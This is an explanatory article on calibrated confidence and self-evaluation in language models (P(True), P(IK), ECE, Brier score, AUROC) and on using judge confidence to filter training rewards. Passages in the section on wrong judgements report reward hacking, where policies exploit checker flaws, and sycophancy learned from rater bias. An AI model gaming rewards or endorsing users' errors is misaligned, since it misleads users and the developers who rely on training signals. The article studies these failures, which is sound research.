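# Self-evaluation and calibrated confidence in language models, and their use in filtering rewards

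## Confidence, calibration and reward judgements

A language model's confidence in an answer is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the answer is correct. Some methods have the model write the number out, while others compute it from the model's outputs. In 1950, Glenn Brier published one of the standard measures for evaluating such probabilities, for use with weather forecasts. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, used two terms that are now common for language models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had models estimate P(True), the probability that a particular proposed answer is correct, and trained models to predict P(IK), the probability of answering a question correctly, before any answer is proposed.

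Confidence scores can also be used in training. Developers improve language models by rewarding good answers, and the grader is often itself a language model, which makes mistakes. If the grader's confidence helps predict those mistakes, a training pipeline can give doubtful grades less weight, drop them, or send them to a better grader. How well this can work depends on two properties of the scores that are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. With perfect calibration, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, regardless of the scores' exact values.

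### How a language model produces probabilities

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The constant $T$ is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a toy customer-support assistant with four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, and deny the request. Their raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which at $T = 1$ give probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A program can always take the most probable token, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random in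 proportion to these probabilities. With sampling, the assistant denies the request about once in fifty runs. The program adds the chosen token to the text, and the model scores the vocabulary again.

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the top token's probability to 0.869, and raising it to 2 cuts the probability to 0.453. The raw scores stay the same, so temperature changes the probability without changing what the model has learned. Reading a token probability as a confidence therefore requires fixing the temperature first.

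These probabilities also differ from confidence in the sense above, because multiplying the token probabilities of an answer gives only the probability of that exact wording. As Kadavath and colleagues point out, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are both right, so the probability is split between them. Either one can therefore have a low probability even when the model is confident about who the president was.

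### How judgements become rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model in training goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes answers to a set of prompts, something scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, builds his account of the methods on one expression, which for a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ reads:

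$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to input $x$. The gradient term is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes this answer more probable. $\Psi$ is a single number that rates how good the answer was. The update makes the answer more probable if $\Psi$ is positive and less probable if it is negative.

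One popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), computes $\Psi$ by sampling several answers to the same prompt, subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so before the division the first answer gets +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25.

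The rewards can come from several places. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Lambert puts the price of one such comparison at about a dollar or more in 2026, and a training run needs scores for a great many fresh answers. So developers train a reward model on the human comparisons and let it do the scoring. The usual design follows the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which the gap between two answers' scores fixes the probability that a person would prefer one to the other:

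$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. A reward model therefore supplies a probability with every comparison, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the model is right in 88% of comparisons with a gap of 2.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the human rater with a judge, which is a language model whose prompt contains grading instructions, the question, and one or two answers. A judgement from a frontier model costs less than a cent by Lambert's figures. The approach became popular with Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model picks the better of two answers according to a written principle. With earlier models, the pick could be whichever of the tokens "A" and "B" had the higher probability, so the same softmax gave both the verdict and a rough confidence in it. When an answer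 can be checked, as in mathematics and programming, a program can compare it with an answer key or run tests on it. A "reward judgement" is any single score or comparison by a judge or reward model that is used to train the policy.

### How a wrong judgement gets into the policy

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preference data has low noise and high bias. Human raters disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgements. A model acting as judge is more consistent, but its mistakes tend to run in the same direction. For example, several studies have documented self-preference, in which judges rate their own answers above those of other models.

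Human judgements are also biased. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, describes how one such bias passes from raters to the trained model. Raters tend to prefer polite and validating answers, even to factual questions, so the reward model fitted to their choices gives agreeable answers higher scores. Training then shifts the policy's token probabilities towards agreement, and the model ends up endorsing users' errors, although nobody intended this.

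Automatic checkers also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of wrong reward verdicts. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

Training can reinforce such errors. Suppose that, of the four answers above, the one with reward 1 is wrong and one of the others is right. The update makes the wrong answer more probable and the right one less probable. On similar prompts, the policy then produces more answers of the wrong kind, and if the judge makes the same error, it rewards them again.

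How much damage follows depends on the pattern of the errors. Write $\rho^+$ for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $\rho^-$ for the share of correct answers that it rejects. If these rates are the same for all answers, whatever their content, then the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

where $r^*$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the language-model checker on MATH-500 the factor in brackets is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about 0.50. Correct answers still earn more than wrong ones on average, but by half as much as a perfect checker would give them. Learning still points the right way. Gupta and Joshi conclude that errors of this random kind mostly slow training, though with a fixed budget they can also lower the accuracy it reaches.

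Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are far worse. In one experiment in the survey, researchers rigged a checker for simple arithmetic tasks to accept wrong answers containing the word "python". The policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. In another, the judge tended to reward phrases that only introduce a chain of reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became just "Thought Process:". Lambert calls the general pattern over-optimization, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality it was supposed to track peaks and then falls.

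The error rates also change as the model being checked gets stronger. The survey reports a checker that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Error rates measured before training can therefore be out of date by the end of it.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

A filter for doubtful judgements needs a score that is low when the judgement is wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that testing whether a score does this requires both a confidence $c_i$ and a label $y_i$ for each item, where $y_i$ is 1 if the item was correct and 0 if it was not. Three measures are standard for this test.

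Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ items into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence. Within each bin $B_m$ it compares the share correct with the average confidence, and it averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A calibration error of zero is perfect, but the value depends on how researchers bin the predictions. Some use intervals of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of items.

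The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Reporting a confidence of 0.5 for every answer gives a Brier score of 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that honest reporting gives the best expected score. If an answer has a true probability $q$ of being correct, reporting $c$ gives an expected score of $q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest exactly when $c = q$.

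AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect item at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins. With ties counting as half a win,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^+ = c^-)$$

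where $c^+$ is the confidence of the correct item and $c^-$ that of the incorrect one. A coin flip gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because only the order matters, adding the same amount to every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged.

### Ten answers, two models

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A reports a confidence of 0.7 every time. Model B reports 0.99 for the seven correct answers and 0.6 for the three wrong ones.

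| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the 7 correct answers | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Confidence in the 3 wrong answers | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| ECE, grouped by reported value | 0 | 0.187 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.108 |

All of Model A's answers fall into one group, with 70% confidence and 70% accuracy, so its ECE is zero. Every pairing of a correct answer with an incorrect one is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21.

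Model B's confident group is off by 0.01, but its other group has a confidence of 0.6 and none of its answers are correct. The ECE is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.187. Model B gives the correct answer higher confidence in all 21 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, and its Brier score is (7 × 0.01² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10, or about 0.108.

Model A has a perfect ECE, but its confidence contains no information about which answers to trust. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that predicting the overall accuracy for every item is enough to push ECE towards zero. With so few items, ECE also depends a good deal on the binning. Ten bins of one answer each would give Model A an ECE of 0.42, because each answer is either right or wrong, not 70% correct.

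Model B has the better Brier score because the score combines both properties. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. The calibration term is a squared version of the gap that ECE measures. Resolution is the degree to which accuracy differs between confidence groups, and it is subtracted, since lower scores are better. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both models. Model A scores 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. Model B scores 0.108 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.108. It is poorly calibrated, but it sorts the answers perfectly, so its resolution cancels the uncertainty term.

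Filtering out the least certain answers requires only discrimination. If we drop the three least certain answers from Model B, the remaining seven are all correct. Model A's confidence doesn't distinguish between its answers, so we can only drop three at random, which leaves 70% correct on average, as before.

A method that uses confidence as a quantity also needs calibration. Suppose each answer is weighted by its confidence. Model B's wrong answers then make up 1.8 of a total weight of 8.73, or 21%. This is better than the 30% of an unweighted count but well above the ideal of zero. Read as probabilities, Model B's confidences imply 8.7 correct answers, but only seven are correct. The same problem arises when a judge's probability is used directly as a training target, called a soft label. It also affects filters with a fixed cut-off, since a rule that drops everything below 0.5 would drop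 none of Model B's errors.

Model B's fault is also easier to fix. Someone with some labelled examples could map its 0.6 to a value near 0 without changing the ranking. Remapping doesn't help Model A, because its right and wrong answers have the same confidence score.

Real systems can behave like Model A. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score because a confidence estimate can be well calibrated on average and still fail to separate successes from failures. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), describes a narrower version of this problem, in which methods with good overall calibration often struggle to tell right from wrong among several answers to the same question. This matters for an algorithm like GRPO, which compares answers to one prompt, because a confidence estimate that only tracks how hard each question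 is can have a respectable AUROC over a whole dataset and still be useless within each group of answers.

### The policy's confidence and the judge's confidence

Training a policy on a judge's verdicts involves two kinds of confidence. The policy's confidence is the probability that its answer is correct, and the judge's confidence is the probability that its verdict on that answer is correct. The two can differ widely. If a policy guesses at a sum with a confidence of 0.1, a judge with the answer key can be almost certain that the guess is wrong. A policy may also have high confidence in each of two good explanations while the judge has no firm basis for ranking one above the other.

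If a judge gives an answer a 0.02 probability of being correct, its confidence that the answer is wrong is 0.98, so a low score is not a sign of doubt. For a yes-or-no verdict, or a comparison of two answers without ties, doubt is greatest at 0.5. A filter that discarded low probabilities instead of those near 0.5 would throw away many of the clearest judgements.

A judge may assign a probability of 0.5 to each of two answers for two reasons. The answers may be equally good, in which case a better judge will not remove the uncertainty. Or the judge may lack the knowledge to tell them apart, in which case a stronger judge or a reference document can help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the standard measures do not distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty.

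*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes LLM judges as systematically more confident than their accuracy supports. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) measures this gap on 490 pairs of answers. Where the judge's token probabilities favoured answer A at 0.98 on average, A was better in 61% of cases. When the judge had to state a probability instead, the group with the highest stated probabilities averaged 0.88 and A was better in 76% of cases, so the judge was still overconfident, but by less.

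Overconfidence of this sort is a calibration error that rescaling can reduce. A shared bias is harder to deal with. A judge that reliably favours flattering answers may do so with high confidence, and a filter on confidence will then keep those verdicts. Measuring the judge's AUROC against labels from a trusted source can expose this bias, which checks of the judge's self-consistency cannot detect.

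The two kinds of confidence are harder to tell apart when a model grades its own answers, as with P(True). In Kadavath and colleagues' set-up, the model could not distinguish its own text from text supplied by someone else, so the number it gave was a judge's confidence about an answer that happened to be its own.

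## Asking a model whether its own answer is correct

Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question, then asked it in a second prompt whether its answer was correct. They called the probability the model assigned to "True" P(True). The method requires no extra training, and researchers still use it as a standard baseline for newer ones.

### The procedure

First, the model answers the question in the ordinary way. Kadavath and colleagues sampled these answers at a temperature of 1. A program then puts the question and the answer into a new prompt with two lettered options:

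```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Proposed Answer: Sydney
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The model doesn't have to write a reply. The program runs it once on this text and reads the probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the two options as the next token. Other tokens usually get some probability too, so a common version of the method divides by the sum of the two:

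$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)}}$$

If option A has a probability of 0.60 and option B has 0.15, P(True) is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. The second form follows from the softmax at a temperature of 1 and shows that P(True) depends only on the gap between the two raw scores.

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, has the model answer "True" or "False" and adds up the probabilities of different spellings, such as a version with a leading space. If a provider hides token probabilities, a program can ask the same question many times and count how often the model replies "True", as in one of two variants in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026). This is more expensive and also coarser, since ten runs can only give multiples of 0.1.

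When a correct answer can be worded in several ways, the wordings split the model's probability between them. P(True) also avoids this problem, because the model judges each wording in a separate prompt, so all of them can score close to 1.

### Calibration on ready-made options

Before asking models about their own answers, Kadavath and colleagues checked whether the probabilities the models assigned to option letters were calibrated. They used four models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. These models had been trained only to predict text, without the later training on human feedback that tends to distort calibration.

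The first test used multiple-choice questions from BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks; MMLU, a set of exam questions from many academic subjects; and several smaller sets. When the prompt labeled the options with letters and the model only had to pick a letter, the largest models were well calibrated. This held even on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and on a hard set of logic questions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved examples.

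Calibration was worse in BIG Bench's default format, which lists options without letters and has the model write out the full answer. Accuracy had no visible relation to calibration across the BIG Bench tasks, so a model could be bad at a task and still assign sensible probabilities to its answers.

A model can answer a multiple-choice question by comparing the options, but to judge a single answer it has to decide whether that answer is right on its own. To test this, "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". On MMLU, accuracy fell sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and putting five or twenty solved examples in the prompt did not fix this.

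True/False questions worked better. Each multiple-choice question yielded two of them, one about the correct option and one about a random incorrect option. The largest model was well calibrated on these questions, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes. P(True) builds on this result, but this was an easy version of the problem, because a random wrong option is often obviously wrong.

### Results on the models' own answers

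"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" then applies the True/False prompt to the models' own answers on five tasks. Three have short answers: TriviaQA's trivia questions, arithmetic problems, and Lambada, in which the model supplies the missing last word of a passage. Two have long answers: GSM8K, which requires written solutions to school math problems, and HumanEval, which requires Python functions that a program then tests.

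Without examples from the task at hand, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. This condition is called zero-shot, though the prompt did contain six other, fixed examples. The largest model's values still separated correct from incorrect answers noticeably. On arithmetic, almost every answer scored above 0.5, whether right or wrong, so a filter with a cut-off at 0.5 would have dropped almost nothing.

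Adding twenty examples from the same task largely repaired the calibration but improved AUROC, the measure of ranking, much less. One plausible reason is that examples with verdicts show the model roughly how often answers on this task are right, which moves all of its estimates up or down without reordering them. This method requires someone to know the correct verdicts for those twenty examples.

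A variant of this method shows the model more of its own attempts. The program samples five answers to a question, lists them in the prompt as brainstormed ideas, and then asks about one of them. For the question above, the list might contain "Canberra" three times, "Sydney" once and "Melbourne" once, followed by the question of whether "Sydney" is right. The list shows the model alternatives and how often each answer came up. Performance improved significantly on the short-answer tasks and by less on GSM8K and HumanEval. This may be because programs that do the same thing rarely match word for word, so the model can't easily count how many of the five agree.

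The combination of twenty examples and five samples had the best Brier score on every task, but the fixed six-example prompt seemed to do better at picking out correct answers on GSM8K and HumanEval with a cut-off at 0.5.

Brier scores can also mislead when comparing models of different sizes. The smaller models got almost every problem in GSM8K, HumanEval and arithmetic wrong. A model that is right 2% of the time can report 0.02 for every answer and get a Brier score of 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02. That score looks excellent, but giving every answer the same probability doesn't help find the correct ones.

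Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were correct substantially more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. This is the most relevant result for someone building a filter, because it concerns the accuracy of the answers a filter would keep.

### Why a model's own answers are hard for it to judge

Kadavath and colleagues expected self-evaluation to be harder than judging options written by people, because a model's own samples may lie close to the boundary between what it would accept and reject, or because the model may be overconfident about them.

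The first reason is that sampling favors errors to which the model already assigns high probability. Suppose training has left a model with a probability of 0.5 for Sydney as the capital of Australia and 0.4 for Canberra. It will often answer "Sydney", and that answer will pass a check that draws on the same associations. The check would reject a random wrong option such as "Oslo", but the model would hardly ever propose it.

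*Position* (2026) makes a related criticism of P(True), which it describes as a test of whether an answer falls within a region of high belief inside the model. On this view, P(True) compares an answer with what the model has learned, and only indirectly with the facts. If a misconception dominates the training data, the model can give the wrong answer and then rate it as likely to be correct.

Kadavath and colleagues tested the effect of authorship by having models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Answers from smaller models were always easier to sort into right and wrong. Larger models were also better judges, including of their own answers.

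In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions, then asked it whether each answer was correct. It got 75.5% of the questions right. It confirmed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Keeping only the confirmed answers would raise accuracy to about 82% and discard about 9% of the answers, roughly five in six of them wrong. A "no" from this model is therefore good evidence of an error, but a "yes" adds little to what we already know from its overall accuracy.

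A repeat of the check used wrong answers that the model had not written. Error detection was measured with d′, a statistic from psychology that is 0 if the model's verdicts are unrelated to the truth and rises as they better separate right answers from wrong ones. It was 1.67 for the model's own answers, 2.57 for plausible wrong answers from outside, and 5.08 for unrelated ones. The model's tendency to say yes also shrank as the wrong answers became less plausible. Part of the leniency comes from the threshold the model uses for saying yes, so a cut-off stricter than 50% would catch more of the errors but would also reject some correct answers.

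Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's check of its own answer can add information beyond the probability with which the model wrote it. Among wrong answers, the probability of the answer's tokens did not predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.48), but a confidence the model had stated earlier did (AUROC 0.74). They compare writing and checking an answer to recall and recognition in human memory, where a person may fail to recall a name but still notice that a suggested one is wrong. When checking, a model can read its finished answer as a whole, which it cannot do while writing.

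The appearance of an answer seems to affect a model's judgment more than knowing that it wrote the answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), models judged their own answers immediately after writing them, and their approval rates were similar to those they gave as outside judges. The visible chain of reasoning misled them in both cases. This is a concern for long answers, where the judge often sees the reasoning.

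A result in *Coding Triangle* (2025) appears to point the other way. When DeepSeek-V3 judged solutions to programming problems, its accuracy on human solutions fell as the problems got harder, but its accuracy on its own solutions rose again for the hardest ones. *Coding Triangle* interprets this as the model recognizing its own mistakes. The rise could also be due to the failure rate, because a judge that rejects everything is highly accurate when nearly everything is wrong. Measuring AUROC at each difficulty level would distinguish the two explanations.

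### Choosing answers and withholding them

A year after P(True), Ren, Zhao and colleagues at Google (2023) used the idea to decide which of several answers a system should give, and when it should give none. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, they sampled four answers to each question and compared two ways of scoring them.

"Sample and Eval" is close to P(True) and asks a yes/no question about each answer. "Sample and Select" puts four sampled answers into a multiple-choice question and uses the probability of the chosen letter as the score. This works well for picking the best answer, but the score is a poor guide to whether that answer is right. If two of the four answers are correct, they split the probability, so the score understates the model's confidence. If all four are wrong, the model still has to pick one, and the score is too high. The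 order of the options can also matter, though averaging over every possible order changed accuracy by less than a percentage point.

A hybrid method brings back "none of the above" to handle the case where all four answers are wrong. It never gives this option as the answer and uses its probability only as a sign of doubt. The method selects an answer by multiple choice, scores it with the yes/no question, and subtracts the probability of "none of the above". An answer with a yes-probability of 0.8 and a "none" probability of 0.3 scores 0.5. The result can be negative, so it is a score for ranking answers and not strictly a confidence.

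On TruthfulQA, Google's PaLM-2 model gave the following results:

| Score | Accuracy of the chosen answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's full text | 48% | 0.40 |
| Sample and Select | 58% | 0.53 |
| Sample and Select with "none of the above" | 58% | 0.73 |
| Sample and Eval | 59% | 0.74 |
| Hybrid with "none of the above" | 58% | 0.75 |

The probability of the full text was worse than chance at ranking answers, and "none of the above" improved a nearly useless score to a decent one. This is compatible with the earlier finding that models choose that option too rarely, because a probability that is always too low can still be higher for the questions on which the model has no good answer.

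The gains did not carry over well to another model or task. With GPT-3 on the same questions, Sample and Eval had an AUROC of 0.48, and PaLM-2 reached only 0.52 on a summarization task. The true figure for summarization may be somewhat higher, because the labels came from a reward model that agreed with human ratings 71% of the time, and label errors pull AUROC towards 0.5. Still, the strong evidence in the paper comes from one model on one dataset.

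### Tests on newer models

In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) repeated these methods on five newer models. The models wrote free answers to questions from TruthfulQA, MMLU and MedMCQA (questions from medical entrance exams). Each cell below gives the model's accuracy, followed by the AUROC of P(True) for a single answer.

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
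|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65%, 0.71 | 56%, 0.62 | 42%, 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60%, 0.51 | 60%, 0.51 | 40%, 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61%, 0.73 | 48%, 0.66 | 31%, 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48%, 0.71 | 38%, 0.67 | 19%, 0.67 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 36%, 0.57 | 35%, 0.67 | 20%, 0.65 |

Most AUROCs are between 0.6 and 0.75, a real but weak signal for deciding which judgements to throw away. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of the open models, was no better than chance on any of the three sets.

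Two features of the test may have lowered the values. The prompt asked whether an answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", so a model could reasonably answer no for a correct but unhelpful answer. And GPT-OSS-120B graded all the answers against the reference solutions, so any grading errors affected every row.

The more elaborate methods sometimes helped. Adding "none of the above" raised the AUROC in 26 of 30 comparisons across the five models. The hybrid version raised the AUROC of the smallest model, Ministral, from 0.65 to 0.74 on MedMCQA. But no method was best in every case, and the best method for one model was often a poor choice for another.

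Phalod found an even wider spread with multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, P(True) from Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.89. Keeping only the half of the answers with the highest P(True) cut the error rate from about 40% to 12%. On TruthfulQA, the same model's AUROC was only 0.67. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.36 there. That means it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than its right ones, so filtering by its confidence would have made the data worse.

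The prompt's wording also mattered in some cases. Presenting the check as an audit raised the AUROC of the small Qwen2.5-1.5B on TruthfulQA from 0.55 to 0.62, but barely changed that of the larger Qwen model. In some settings, P(True) ranked answers better than a simple baseline but had a worse Brier score or calibration error. Such a score may be good enough for dropping answers but unsuitable as a training target.

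The other model on which P(True) failed in Phalod's experiment was an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model. Its P(True) was at or below chance on both datasets. GPT-OSS-120B is also a reasoning model. P(True) is measured from a single token before the model does any reasoning, which may work poorly for models that normally reason before answering, but neither experiment tested that explanation.

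P(True) also performs poorly on questions about data in tables. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), its AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.61 across three models. Google's Gemini had an AUROC of 0.51 with P(True) but 0.81 when it stated its confidence as a number, so the model evidently had information about its errors that the True/False question failed to bring out.

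Published results range from 0.36 to 0.89, so a figure for one model and task is little help in predicting the figure for another. Anyone who wants to filter rewards with P(True) has to measure how well it works on their own labelled examples.

### Does verification improve faster than generation?

Kadavath and colleagues inferred from their results that verification improves faster than generation as models grow. Self-evaluation improved with size, even though larger models write better and more convincing answers, which should make the errors harder to spot. The gap in accuracy between all answers and those with P(True) above 0.5 also widened. If the inference is right, larger models would be more useful judges of their own work, which would help with training on a model's own judgements.

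The widening gap is weaker evidence than it seems. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are correct, $h$ the share of correct answers that the filter keeps, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it keeps. The accuracy of the remaining answers is

$$\frac{a h}{a h + (1-a) f}$$

A judge that keeps 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones would raise a model's accuracy from 5% to about 10%, a gain of 5 percentage points, or from 50% to 67%, a gain of 17. The gap between filtered and unfiltered accuracy more than triples, even though the judge is no better at verification. Since the smallest models failed nearly all the math and programming problems, some of the widening must come from this effect. The effect reverses at high accuracy, where the same judge would add only about 5 points to a model that starts at 90%.

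The experiment in which models judged one another's answers is better evidence because the answers stay the same while the judge changes. Larger judges had higher AUROCs, so verification improves with size. Whether it improves faster than generation is harder to establish because accuracy and AUROC have no common unit.

Later work is divided on whether larger models are better at judging answers. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites earlier research that found the advantage of verification grew with model size on tasks with checkable answers. Its own method, which trains a model on pairwise comparisons of answers, also helped larger models more. The trained model beat the original in 55% of comparisons at 0.6 billion parameters and in 75% at 14 billion. Among the models that Kapikiran and colleagues tested, however, accuracy rose with size but AUROC did not, and the most accurate model did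 not have the best AUROC on any of the three datasets. Larger models could still be better at judging, because each model judged its own answers, and a stronger model's answers are harder to judge. The result does suggest that answering and judging improve at a similar pace, so the net advantage stays about the same.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, offer a way to reconcile some of these results, at least for factual knowledge. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. After each pass through the data, they tested whether the models could state a fact and whether they could verify it. In every model family, the models learned to verify facts before they learned to state them. With further training, generation usually caught up. Training on unrelated facts then made generation collapse while verification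 declined slowly, so verification was ahead again.

Commercial models showed the same pattern with real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. It could neither recall nor verify old lottery numbers well, since few texts repeat them, but it could do both for recent stock prices. Verification therefore has an advantage over recall when a model has seen a fact often enough to recognize it but not often enough to recall it. A larger model recognizes some facts that a smaller one can't, and recalls others that the smaller one can only recognize, so the average advantage can grow or shrink with model size.

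These figures probably overstate how well models evaluate themselves, since the wrong scores came from the researchers and not from the model's own mistakes. Davidson and colleagues also found two faults that matter when models are used as judges. After the researchers changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models stated the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. Smaller models distilled from larger ones, meaning trained to imitate them, also kept more of the ability to accept correct statements than to reject incorrect ones. Small models are attractive as judges because a training run needs so many judgements, but a filter depends on the ability to reject wrong answers.

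## Training a model to predict which questions it can answer

P(True) requires a proposed answer to judge, and it relies on whatever self-checking ability a model learned in ordinary training. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models directly to estimate, before writing any answer, the probability that they would answer a question correctly. This probability is called P(IK).

If a judge had a reliable P(IK) for its own verdicts, a training pipeline could save money by sending hard comparisons to a stronger judge before the weaker one produces a verdict. This only works if the estimate is also reliable on questions unlike those used to train it.

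### The training procedure

To set the training target, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question from the model at a temperature of 1 and marked each one right or wrong. The target is the share of correct answers, which is an estimate of the true P(IK). If 20 of the 30 are correct, the target is about 0.67.

The training set represented this fraction with copies. It contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The loss was cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label. If the model predicts $p$ each time it sees this question, the total loss is

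$$L(p) = -20 \ln p - 10 \ln (1-p)$$

The derivative is $-20/p + 10/(1-p)$, which is zero at $p = 2/3$. Thirty contradictory labels therefore have the same effect as one soft label of 0.67.

These labels are noisy. For a question with a true success rate of 2/3, the rate estimated from 30 samples has a standard error of $\sqrt{(2/3)(1/3)/30}$, or about 0.09, so 17 or 23 correct answers would not be unusual. Kadavath and colleagues used batches of 7,680 examples and found that large batches were important because of this noise.

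The prediction comes from a value head, an extra output that turns the model's internal activations into a single number. Training adjusted the whole model along with the head, using only the head's output at the last token of the question. Kadavath and colleagues also considered having the model state a percentage in words. They had hoped solved examples would help this version on new tasks, but early experiments showed no major gains.

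The target can mislead when a random guess is likely to be right. If the question is "Name a composite integer between 1 and 100", a model that picks integers from that range at random will be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) will be about 0.75 even if it cannot identify composite numbers.

### A probability about the question

P(IK) depends only on the question and the model, while P(True) also depends on the particular answer being judged. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out what follows from this difference. Let $\mu$ be the model's expected accuracy on a question, meaning the share of its answers that would be correct over endless sampling. Even a perfect P(IK) has an expected Brier score of $\mu(1-\mu)$ when scored against a single sampled answer, because the model's answers vary. For the question above, with $\mu = 2/3$, that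 is 0.22. A score for a particular answer could in principle do better, since it can be high for right answers and low for wrong ones.

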